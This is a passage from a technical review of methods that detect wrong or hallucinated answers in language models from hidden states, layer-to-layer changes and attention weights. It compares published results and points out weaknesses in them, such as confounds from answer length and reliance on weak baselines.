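The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. But within each question, the detector can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.50. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports this within-question AUROC alongside the usual one for the same reason. The within-question AUROC requires at least one right and one wrong answer per question, so it leaves out questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

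Gekhman and colleagues' measure also compares answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the gap they found. But their probe reads complete answers, whereas Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied the test to reasoning that had not yet reached an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It had to judge whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown, and the probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin kept only attempts in which a text filter found no stated answer in those tokens.

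On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probabilities. Much of this lead was due to the weak baseline. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683, while log-probabilities combined with simple puzzle features, such as the number of proof steps and prompt length, had 0.681. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

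In 73 held-out pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time (interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the log-probabilities and puzzle features. Both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, so the probe was detecting something other than difficulty.

The probe seems to have picked up early signs that the model would answer prematurely, and often wrongly. In 78 per cent of the pairs in this second set, the wrong attempt gave its answer earlier in the text than the right attempt did. The probe ordered 76 per cent of these pairs correctly but only 52 per cent of the others. The signs were also visible in the text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ordered 75 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly.

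The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe correctly ordered 53 per cent of 253 pairs on school maths problems and 57 per cent of 102 pairs on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50 per cent. Kirin reasonably describes these tests as unresolved, because they are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

### What hidden states add to other evidence

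For someone building an error detector, whether a probe improves on signals that are easier to compute matters more than what it detects. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this improvement on two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. In the first, a model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. They counted a response as an error if it contained a nonexistent catalogue number. The second was a multiple-choice test.

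Their baseline was much broader than token probabilities. It combined five predictors, based on the answer itself, its format, its full text or the text of the chosen option, the prompt, and a set of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers. They then added a sixth predictor, a probe on hidden states, and compared the AUROCs:

| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Baseline and probe | Gain |
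|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Used by itself, the probe did best on the catalogue numbers, but it added least to the baseline there because the baseline was already close to perfect. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Part of this may be memorization, because the same invented number could appear in both the training and the test data, and the study doesn't show how well the baseline would work on numbers that weren't in the training data.

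The gains look more alike when measured as shares of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The probe closed 14 per cent of that distance for both models on catalogue numbers, and 16 and 24 per cent on multiple choice. So a gain of 0.002 compared with 0.060 does not mean that the hidden states held only one-thirtieth as much new information.

The gain also depends on how much information the baseline uses. Llama often explained its choice, but the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, the baseline's score rose to 0.769 and the probe's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Leaving out the token probabilities and sampling signals increased the probe's gain but made the combined detector worse, so a large gain over a weak baseline is no reason to prefer hidden states.

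### Do different tasks share one direction?

If hidden states had a single direction for correctness, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven data sets, including general knowledge, biology and maths problems. They compared the probes' weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

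cosine = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| × |w₂|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of data sets had a cosine below 0.5, and probes usually did worse on other data sets than on their own. The exceptions were sets of similar factual questions. For example, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7, and their probes transferred well to each other.

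"Orthogonal" is too strong for this result. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The hidden states had 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.5 would be a considerable similarity.

A low cosine also doesn't prove that two probes detect different things. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while another puts all its weight on the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of zero, yet the probes give every answer the same score. Kazei found a similar result for refusals. Three methods of finding a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing the hidden state along any of them made most wrong answers start like refusals.

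Failed transfer is better evidence than the angles. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six data sets, and it did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. The best weighted sum they could find of the six other probes also fell short, even though they chose the weights using labelled answers from the seventh set. A probe trained on all seven sets together did nearly as well as the separate ones, so one linear probe can cover several tasks if its training data includes them.

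Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, replaced the fitted probe with the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers to the same 50 questions. Subtracting the hidden state for a blank answer instead gave a more consistent direction, but it mainly detected that an answer was present. With Gemma 2 2B, the blank-answer direction picked the right option on 27.6 per cent of science questions, compared with 66.5 per cent for the wrong-answer direction and 44.4 per cent for the model's log-probabilities.

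In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA had cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. In Gemma 2 2B they were partly aligned. Despite the low cosines, a direction found on science questions also worked on MMLU subjects in the same field, where it beat log-probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points. It failed on TruthfulQA. The direction may partly reflect how familiar an answer is, which would help on ordinary knowledge questions but not on TruthfulQA, where the familiar answer is often false.

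Transfer also varies between models. When Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions without retraining, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, transfer between the same sets collapsed.

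## Changes from layer to layer

A probe usually reads the hidden state at one layer. Other methods measure how the state changes from layer to layer. Two generated tokens can have the same final probability of 0.87 even though one became the top prediction in the first few layers and the other only near the end. If late changes correlate with errors, or with correct recall, measuring them should help to judge the answer.

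### The logit lens

The usual way to follow a prediction through the layers is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the output step, which normally uses only the last hidden state, to the hidden state after any layer:

pₗ = softmax(W × norm(hₗ))

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling and W is its output matrix. This gives usable results because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the state changes gradually. Suppose a model with 32 layers chooses between the same three cities as before:

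| Layer | Logits (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne) | Probability of Canberra | Probability of Sydney | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Sydney was ahead until some point between layers 16 and 24. A predictable word such as "of" might already have a probability of 0.87 at layer 8 and keep it through the later layers.

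Training fits the output matrix to the last layer only, so applying it to early layers can give misleading readings. The tuned lens (2023) first applies a learned linear correction to each layer's state. This correction seems to make little difference for detecting errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether three Llama models had answered trivia questions correctly, and the AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.85 with the tuned lens and 0.79 to 0.85 without it.

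### Entropy at every layer

The last column of the table shows the simplest measure of the path, the entropy of the prediction at each depth. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, compute it at three places in every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state. They apply the logit lens to each of these vectors z and take the entropy H of the resulting prediction:

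H(softmax(W × norm(z)))

The idea is that attention brings in information from the text, while the feed-forward unit supplies what the model learned in training. If the two favour different tokens, the prediction should sharpen more slowly. A model with 28 layers yields 84 numbers per answer, and a small neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers go with errors.

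The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Each set supplied up to 10,000 examples, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 and averaged 0.91. ICR Probe, an earlier method that also tracks changes between layers, averaged 0.79. Using only the hidden state's entropy at every layer gave 0.87, so the other two places added about 0.04.

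Four of the twelve combinations allow a comparison between the path and its end point, because the best single layer there was the last one:

| Model and questions | Entropy at last layer | Hidden-state entropy, all layers | All three entropies, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
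| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The earlier layers clearly contain information that the final entropy doesn't. But the final entropy is a single number, and a probe on the full hidden state at the last layer might capture the same information.

Some of the signal may also come from the wording of the answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the best single layers on HaluEval and SQuAD2 were the second and third of 42, where the model has hardly begun to combine words. Yang and colleagues ran the models on supplied text, and another model had written the false answers in HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the AUROC of their probe on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead.

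### The length and angle of the steps

Chain-of-Embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, does not convert hidden states into predictions at all. It averages the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, which leaves one vector per layer, h₀ to h_L, and treats these as points on a path. Each step has a length and an angle:

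Mₗ = |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ|

Aₗ = arccos[(hₗ₊₁·hₗ) / (|hₗ₊₁| × |hₗ|)]

The first version of the score, CoE-R, compares each step with the direct route from h₀ to h_L, which has length M* and angle A*:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σₗ (Mₗ/M* − Aₗ/A*)

Suppose a path in two dimensions starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1) after two steps. If it passes through (0.5, 0.5), it is a straight line and the score is 0. If it passes through (3, 3), the angles are the same but the path is 5.1 times as long as the direct route, so the score is 2.05. A high score is supposed to indicate a correct answer. With Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer paths relative to the direct route and smaller changes in angle.

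A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as a vector with length Mₗ and direction Aₗ, and uses the length of the average vector as the score. This makes the score less sensitive to a few extreme values.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows each version's average AUROC across the models, alongside that of the best of ten other methods that need no labels.

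| Questions | Best other method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.66 (token entropy) | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 (token entropy) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.56 (agreement under varied prompts) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.59 (EigenScore) | 0.67 | 0.65 |

CoE-R failed seriously on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, which is not visible in the averages. Its AUROC was only 0.38, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Step length alone scored 0.75 and CoE-C scored 0.77, which suggests that the angle term caused the failure. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, length alone (0.75) did slightly better than CoE-R or CoE-C.

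The score needs no training, but the researchers used some labels to design it. They compared right and wrong answers from Qwen2-7B on four of their six data sets and concluded that long steps and small angles were signs of a right answer. The results for the other six models are better evidence, since they test whether the rule works on models that weren't used to choose it.

A bigger problem is that the ten other methods did not include answer length. Averaging over many tokens cancels out much of what is specific to each token, so the averaged vectors, and the steps between them, may shrink as the answer grows. Since long mathematics solutions are more often wrong, step length could predict their errors partly because it reflects the solution's length.

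### Early layers against late layers

The third approach compares predictions at different layers. It became widely known through *DoLa*, a method for choosing tokens rather than detecting errors. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) noticed that LLaMA-7B's predictions for function words and words copied from the question stopped changing by the middle layers, while its predictions for names and dates kept changing until near the end. They took this as a sign that later layers add factual knowledge, so they gave more weight to the changes made in those layers.

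At each step, DoLa finds the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by

log p_final(token) − log p_early(token)

It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest, since otherwise an implausible token could score highest because its probability rose from nearly zero to a value that is still very low. In the three-city example, this rule excludes Melbourne. With layer 16 as the early layer, Canberra scores log(0.87/0.24), or about 1.27, and Sydney scores −1.74. Softmax over these two scores raises the probability of Canberra from 0.87 to 0.95.

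On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27 to 41 per cent for LLaMA-7B and from 35 to 49 per cent for LLaMA-65B. On school mathematics, it helped the largest model slightly, from 51 to 54 per cent, but not the smallest.

These results don't make a late change a warning sign. In the researchers' own example, the tokens that settled late were "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the correct answer to a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, even treat late settling as a good sign in long reasoning. They measure the distance between the predictions at layer l and at the last layer by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

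D = H((p_L + pₗ)/2) − H(p_L)/2 − H(pₗ)/2

where H is entropy. D is zero when the predictions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less, and it counts as "deep-thinking" if that layer lies in roughly the last 15 per cent of the network. The score is the share of such tokens. The threshold is fairly loose. In the three-city example D is already below 0.5 at layer 8, when Sydney is still well ahead.

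The researchers sampled 25 answers per question from eight variants of reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the answers into five groups by score and correlated the groups' average scores with their accuracy. The mean correlation over the 32 combinations of model variant and question set was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best confidence measure and 0.59 for preferring shorter answers. Each correlation used only five points, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant on its own. Thirty of the 32 correlations were positive, but each group mixed answers to easy and hard questions, so the score may partly reflect difficulty. The comparison also can't show whether late settling helps predict accuracy once length is taken into account.

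*HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network on labelled answers to learn which changes between layers matter. It compares layers two apart using the cosine between their vectors and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another. It does this for both hidden states and attention, averages the results over tokens, and adds features of the token probabilities. The network then computes a score from these features.

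With LLaMA-2-7B, HalluShift had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on four question sets, compared with 0.57 to 0.78 for perplexity. But HalluShift was the only method in this comparison that learned from labelled right and wrong answers, and an ordinary supervised probe might have done as well. On TruthfulQA, the layer measures alone reached 0.85, and adding token probabilities raised this to 0.90. There is no result for a classifier trained on token probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much the layer measures contributed to the 0.90.

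Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a much worse result for HalluShift on TruthfulQA, 0.43 with Llama-3.3-70B. However, they tested a reduced version that uses one cosine distance between two layers and no trained classifier, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

Yang and colleagues compared two of these measures more directly. They trained the same kind of classifier on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer and the last, apparently with Llama 3 8B. This classifier averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, compared with 0.91 for TriLens, and combining the two gave no improvement. However, TriLens uses three numbers per layer, while the divergence uses one. Hidden-state entropy also uses one number per layer and averaged 0.88, though it did slightly worse than the divergence on TriviaQA.

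### Do the differences add anything?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe provides the clearest test of layer differences. It uses four layers between 60 and 85 per cent of the way through the network. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the difference between their hidden-state vectors, the length of that difference and the cosine between the vectors. A second probe takes the hidden states themselves, joined end to end. Both probes are logistic regressions.

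| Average AUROC over twelve models | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Layer differences (DRIFT) | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| Joined layers | 0.883 | 0.718 |
| One layer (SAPLMA) | 0.879 | 0.706 |

On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the differences added nothing measurable. The gap of 0.004 is much smaller than the 95% interval for a single model, which ran from 0.889 to 0.938 for Llama-3.3-70B. On TruthfulQA, the joined layers did better for all twelve models. One passage in the paper lists only three layers for the joined probe. If that is correct, the probe did better with less information.

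The differences could hardly have won, because a linear probe on the joined vectors can produce any score that a linear probe on the differences can. If a probe gives the difference b − a the weights w, its score is w·b − w·a, and a probe on the joined vectors gets the same score by giving b the weights w and a the weights −w. But adding the same vector to every layer leaves all the differences unchanged, so a probe on the differences can't detect it. The only new information in DRIFT is the six lengths and six cosines.

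This comparison can't show whether the path matters, because the joined layers also contain the path. The comparison with SAPLMA, which uses one layer, is more relevant. SAPLMA matched DRIFT on HaluBench and beat it on TruthfulQA, so a single well-chosen layer was enough on these data. In a separate test with Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT's four layers together reached 0.915 on HaluBench and the best single layer reached 0.898, a difference that is again within the margin of error.

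The best evidence that the path through the layers helps predict correctness comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the models' own answers. They gave a classifier the entropy at each layer, along with the rank and probability of the token the model eventually chose. For all six models, on both trivia and multiple-choice questions, the layers before the last predicted correctness better than the last layer alone. Yet the most important individual features on the trivia questions were the entropy and token probability at the last layer. The classifier also had dozens of layers to use in one case and only one in the other, and the layers just before the last are already close to the final state.

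A more convincing test would start with a model's right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for length and final token probability. One classifier would get the last layer's full hidden state and token probabilities, and a second would get the same inputs plus the changes between layers. If the second did better on new sets of questions, the earlier layers would contain useful information that the last layer lacks. Shuffling the layers separately for each answer would then show whether their order matters. If the second classifier did just as well on shuffled layers, its advantage would come from the additional measurements rather than their order.

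## Attention weights

Attention determines which earlier tokens contribute to each new one. If attention falls on the wrong words, or on no words in particular, the output may be wrong. Researchers first tested this idea in machine translation, where it is fairly clear which source words should matter.

### Attention as word alignment

Each time a translation model generates a word, it computes an attention weight for every word of the source sentence. These weights roughly indicate which source words correspond to the generated word, although *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) notes that they do not always agree with the true word alignment.

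Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, assumed that scattered attention suggests a poor translation. They measured the scatter by entropy:

attention entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ log aₜⱼ

where aₜⱼ is the weight on source token j when the model writes output token t, and T is the number of output tokens. With four source tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17 for one step, while four weights of 0.25 give the maximum, 1.39.

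Their confidence score subtracts this entropy and a similar one that measures how widely each source token's weight is spread over the output. (The printed formula adds the entropies, but the reported scores subtract them.) It also subtracts a penalty for source tokens with too little or too much attention in total:

coverage penalty = (1/J) Σⱼ log(1 + (1 − Σₜ aₜⱼ)²)

where J is the number of source tokens. A token with a total weight of 1 adds nothing to the sum, an ignored token adds 0.69, and a token with a total of 2.5 adds 1.18.

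The score worked on extreme cases but was nearly useless on ordinary sentences. A good translation about a man with "a broad heart" scored −2.0, while a translation that turned a sentence about traffic accidents in Latvia into one about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue" scored −5.8. Volunteers also compared two systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction. When they preferred one translation, the one they preferred also had the better score 54 per cent of the time for translations into Latvian and 42 per cent for translations into English.

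Rikters and Fishel suspect that the score penalizes free translations too heavily, since some of their words have no direct counterpart. Their example is not convincing, because the translation the volunteers liked says that a man "has died this week" but leaves out that he was a chef and was found in the stairwell of a mall.

The score could also be too high. Output that stays very close to the source text has neat one-to-one attention, and one such output originally received a confidence of 95 per cent. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) added a penalty for similarity to the source, which lowered its confidence to 25 per cent.

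### Why averaging fails in chat models

In Fomicheva and colleagues' translation study, attention entropy predicted quality much better for the best head than for the average head. In Huang and colleagues' study of chat models, neither the average entropy across heads nor the lowest was very useful.

One reason is that attention heads have different functions. One may attend to the previous token while another links a name to its earlier mentions, and only a few may behave differently when the answer is wrong. If so, an average over a thousand heads mostly reflects the heads that don't change.

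Another reason is that much of the attention goes to tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compute a token's sink score as the average weight it receives from the positions that can attend to it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the token with the highest score was almost always in the prompt and was typically the beginning-of-text marker.

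A sink makes entropy less sensitive to changes in the rest of the attention. Without a sink, entropy rises from 0 to 2.30 when a head's attention shifts from a single relevant word to an even spread over ten words. If 0.9 of the weight stays on the opening marker and the other 0.1 makes the same shift, entropy rises only from 0.33 to 0.56. Choosing the head with the lowest entropy may make this worse, since that head could attend almost entirely to the sink.

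Scattered attention can also be appropriate. Huang and colleagues note that a translation model usually works on one or two source tokens at a time, whereas a chat answer may draw on many places. They write that such dispersed attention has low entropy, but its entropy is actually high. A sentence that sums up four paragraphs should have high attention entropy, while a wrong date copied from one place may have low entropy.

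### One head in each layer

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, use one head per layer instead of an average, and only that head's weight on the previous token. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, the model answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the previous token a fairly high weight throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

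One suggested explanation is that when a model makes something up, it relies less on the immediate context and more on what usually comes next in such texts. The experiments show a correlation but do not test this explanation.

Their method, RAUQ, needs no labelled answers:

1. In each layer in the middle third of the network, find the head with the highest average weight on the previous token over the answer.
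2. Set the first token's confidence c₁ to its probability p₁. For each later token, compute cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁, where aᵢ is the chosen head's weight on the previous token.
3. Average −log cᵢ over the answer to get the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty of any of these layers.

The second step carries doubt forward because a token can be very probable merely because it follows from an earlier mistake. After a model has wrongly written "Sydney", for example, "Harbour" may be easy to predict. For base models α is 0.2, which gives this three-token example:

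| Token | Probability | Weight on previous token | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | none | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.50 |

The uncertainty is 0.40. If the last attention weight were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the third token's confidence would fall to 0.23 and the uncertainty would rise to 0.66, even though the token probabilities would stay the same.

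The formula's uncertainty also depends on answer length, even when the model is certain of every token. If every token has a probability of 1 and every attention weight is 0.7, the confidences are 1, 0.76, 0.63 and so on, falling towards 0.45. The uncertainty is then 0 for a one-token answer, 0.25 for three tokens and nearly 0.79 for a long answer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score ranks outputs for discarding, with the most uncertain discarded first. A random order gets 0 and a perfect order gets 1. These values are calculated only up to the point where half the outputs have been discarded.

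| Score | Questions (7 sets) | Summaries (3 sets) | Translation (2 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Attention Score | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Attention Score, an earlier method, averages the logarithms of attention weights over all heads. RAUQ did clearly better than Attention Score, but its lead over perplexity was small, and it had no lead on summaries. The average lead in AUROC was only 0.006. The comparison did not include answer length alone as a baseline, so some of the lead could come from the length effect.

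Attention seems to help. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full RAUQ formula scored 0.413 on average, compared with 0.330 without the attention weights, 0.388 without the carried-over confidence, and 0.370 for perplexity. The summarization results look less stable. RAUQ scored 0.452 for this model on one set of news summaries in the main results, but two later tables in the same paper give 0.157 and 0.189 for what appears to be the same test.

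The version of RAUQ for instruction-tuned models replaces token probability with a measure based on entropy and uses a higher α of 0.9, which gives attention much less weight. It averaged 0.379 on two such models, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone.

Like token probabilities, RAUQ misses errors that many people believe. Of the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty, 19 were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 with the lowest uncertainty, mostly because they repeated common misbeliefs. The method added 0.3 per cent to the run time, compared with more than 400 per cent for methods that sample extra answers. It needs only one attention weight per head for each token, but fast attention code does not store these weights.

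### Attention to the source or to the model's own text

When a model summarizes a document, a sentence that draws mainly on the summary so far may have lost touch with the document. *Lookback Lens* (2024) measures this with the lookback ratio, which it computes for each head and each new token:

lookback ratio = P / (P + R)

where P is the average weight on the prompt's tokens and R is the average weight on the answer's tokens so far. (Binkowski and colleagues put R on top instead, so in their version a high value means the opposite.) Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 20 so far. If the prompt gets 0.6 of the weight in total, P is 0.006, R is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.23. If the prompt gets 0.9, the ratio is 0.64.

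A head can have a high ratio without using the document, because the prompt's 0.9 could all fall on the opening marker. Binkowski and colleagues distinguish such a sink in the prompt from reliance on the source. *Lookback Lens* therefore trains a linear classifier on the ratios of all heads, so that it can learn to ignore such heads. This classifier detected unsupported text slightly better than one trained on hidden states, and it transferred better between question answering and summarization in both directions.

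*Lookback Lens* transferred poorly in a broader test by Vazhentsev and colleagues. It scored 0.50 on the scale used for RAUQ when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but averaged 0.17 when trained on the other data sets and tested on one it had not seen. The best trained method in this second test used hidden states and token probabilities and reached 0.28. RAUQ, which needs no training, scored 0.43 in both. The findings probably differ because the *Lookback Lens* paper tested transfer between two tasks that both supply a source text, whereas the broader test also included trivia and mathematics.

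A classifier of this kind is also specific to one model, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. If two heads in a layer were swapped, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, the layer's output would not change. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. At a token containing a false detail, the correlation between the ratios of heads with the same layer and number was only 0.04.

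The LEMON detector uses attention weights and token probabilities to detect hallucinations. It treats tokens as points in a network, joined by their attention weights in every head, and gives the same result however the heads within a layer are ordered. On models it had not been trained on, it detected hallucinations better than the other methods tested, including a classifier that first tried to match the heads of the training model to those of the test model.

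### Attention as a graph

Other methods also treat a text as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links, but summarize its overall shape. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) uses the graph's Laplacian, which is a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives minus the matrix of attention weights. The eigenvalues of a Laplacian can reveal bottlenecks in a graph, which might show where information is blocked. A trained classifier uses the largest eigenvalues from each head and layer. On trivia questions, the ten largest separated right from wrong answers more clearly than Attention Score did.

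The eigenvalues turn out to be very simple. A token can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues of such a table are its diagonal entries. Binkowski and colleagues show that each one is a token's sink score minus the weight that the token gives itself. Suppose three tokens have these weights in one head:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
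|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sink score (column average, without the zeros) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |

The first token has the highest sink score but the lowest eigenvalue, because it can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. The largest eigenvalues therefore come from other tokens. This may help detect errors, since Binkowski and colleagues find that lower-ranked sinks, which often lie in the answer, matter most for that task.

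Their own detector, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction and trains a logistic regression on the highest sink scores in each head. They report that it beat other attention methods in most tests across four models and seven data sets. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors (the vectors that the attention weights multiply), so it tended to pick tokens that have a real effect on the hidden state.

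*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) looks for loops in the graph. Three tokens form a loop if each is linked to the other two. The method averages the heads in each layer and keeps the strongest 10 per cent of the links. Moving from one layer to the next, it adds the next layer's links and then removes those that only the earlier layer had. This lets it record the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. It turns the record into a 32-by-32 image, and a classifier learns which images go with errors.

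Samaga and colleagues expect true statements to have stable loops that last through many layers, and hallucinations to have many short-lived ones. But their main experiments drop loops that last fewer than five layers, which removes much of the evidence that would test this idea. Text length may also affect the results, because the number of loops in a layer depends mostly on it. In a 500-token text, a tenth of the weights is about 12,500 links, which form roughly 12,000 independent loops regardless of content. The study has no comparison with length alone.

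The headline results are the best of several runs. The averages over five runs are lower (AUROC):

| Model and questions | Laplacian eigenvalues | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

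On average, HalluZig did better than the eigenvalues on TruthfulQA and worse on Natural Questions. The TruthfulQA results are uncertain because the labels can be very unbalanced. In one case 711 of the 817 answers had the same label, so a test set containing one fifth of the answers would have only about 21 with the opposite label. Samaga and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging the heads may hide a signal that appears in only one of them.

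### Trained uncertainty heads

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) feed attention weights to a small transformer called an uncertainty head, instead of summarizing them with a formula. The uncertainty head is a separate network of about 10 million parameters, not an attention head. For each token, it receives the weights that every attention head in the main model gives to the last few tokens, usually two to five, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It then estimates whether a given claim in the text is false, without changing the main model.

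For training, the language model wrote biographies of well-known people, and GPT-4o split them into claims and labelled each one. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. The researchers then tested the network on seven other subjects, including cities, films and historical events, and on biographies in three other languages.

Performance is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over all cut-offs. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of false claims in the data. The first two rows are for Mistral 7B and the others are for Gemma 2 9B.

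| Test | Guessing | Claim-conditioned probability | SAPLMA (hidden states) | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Seven new subjects, average | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| English biographies | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian biographies | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
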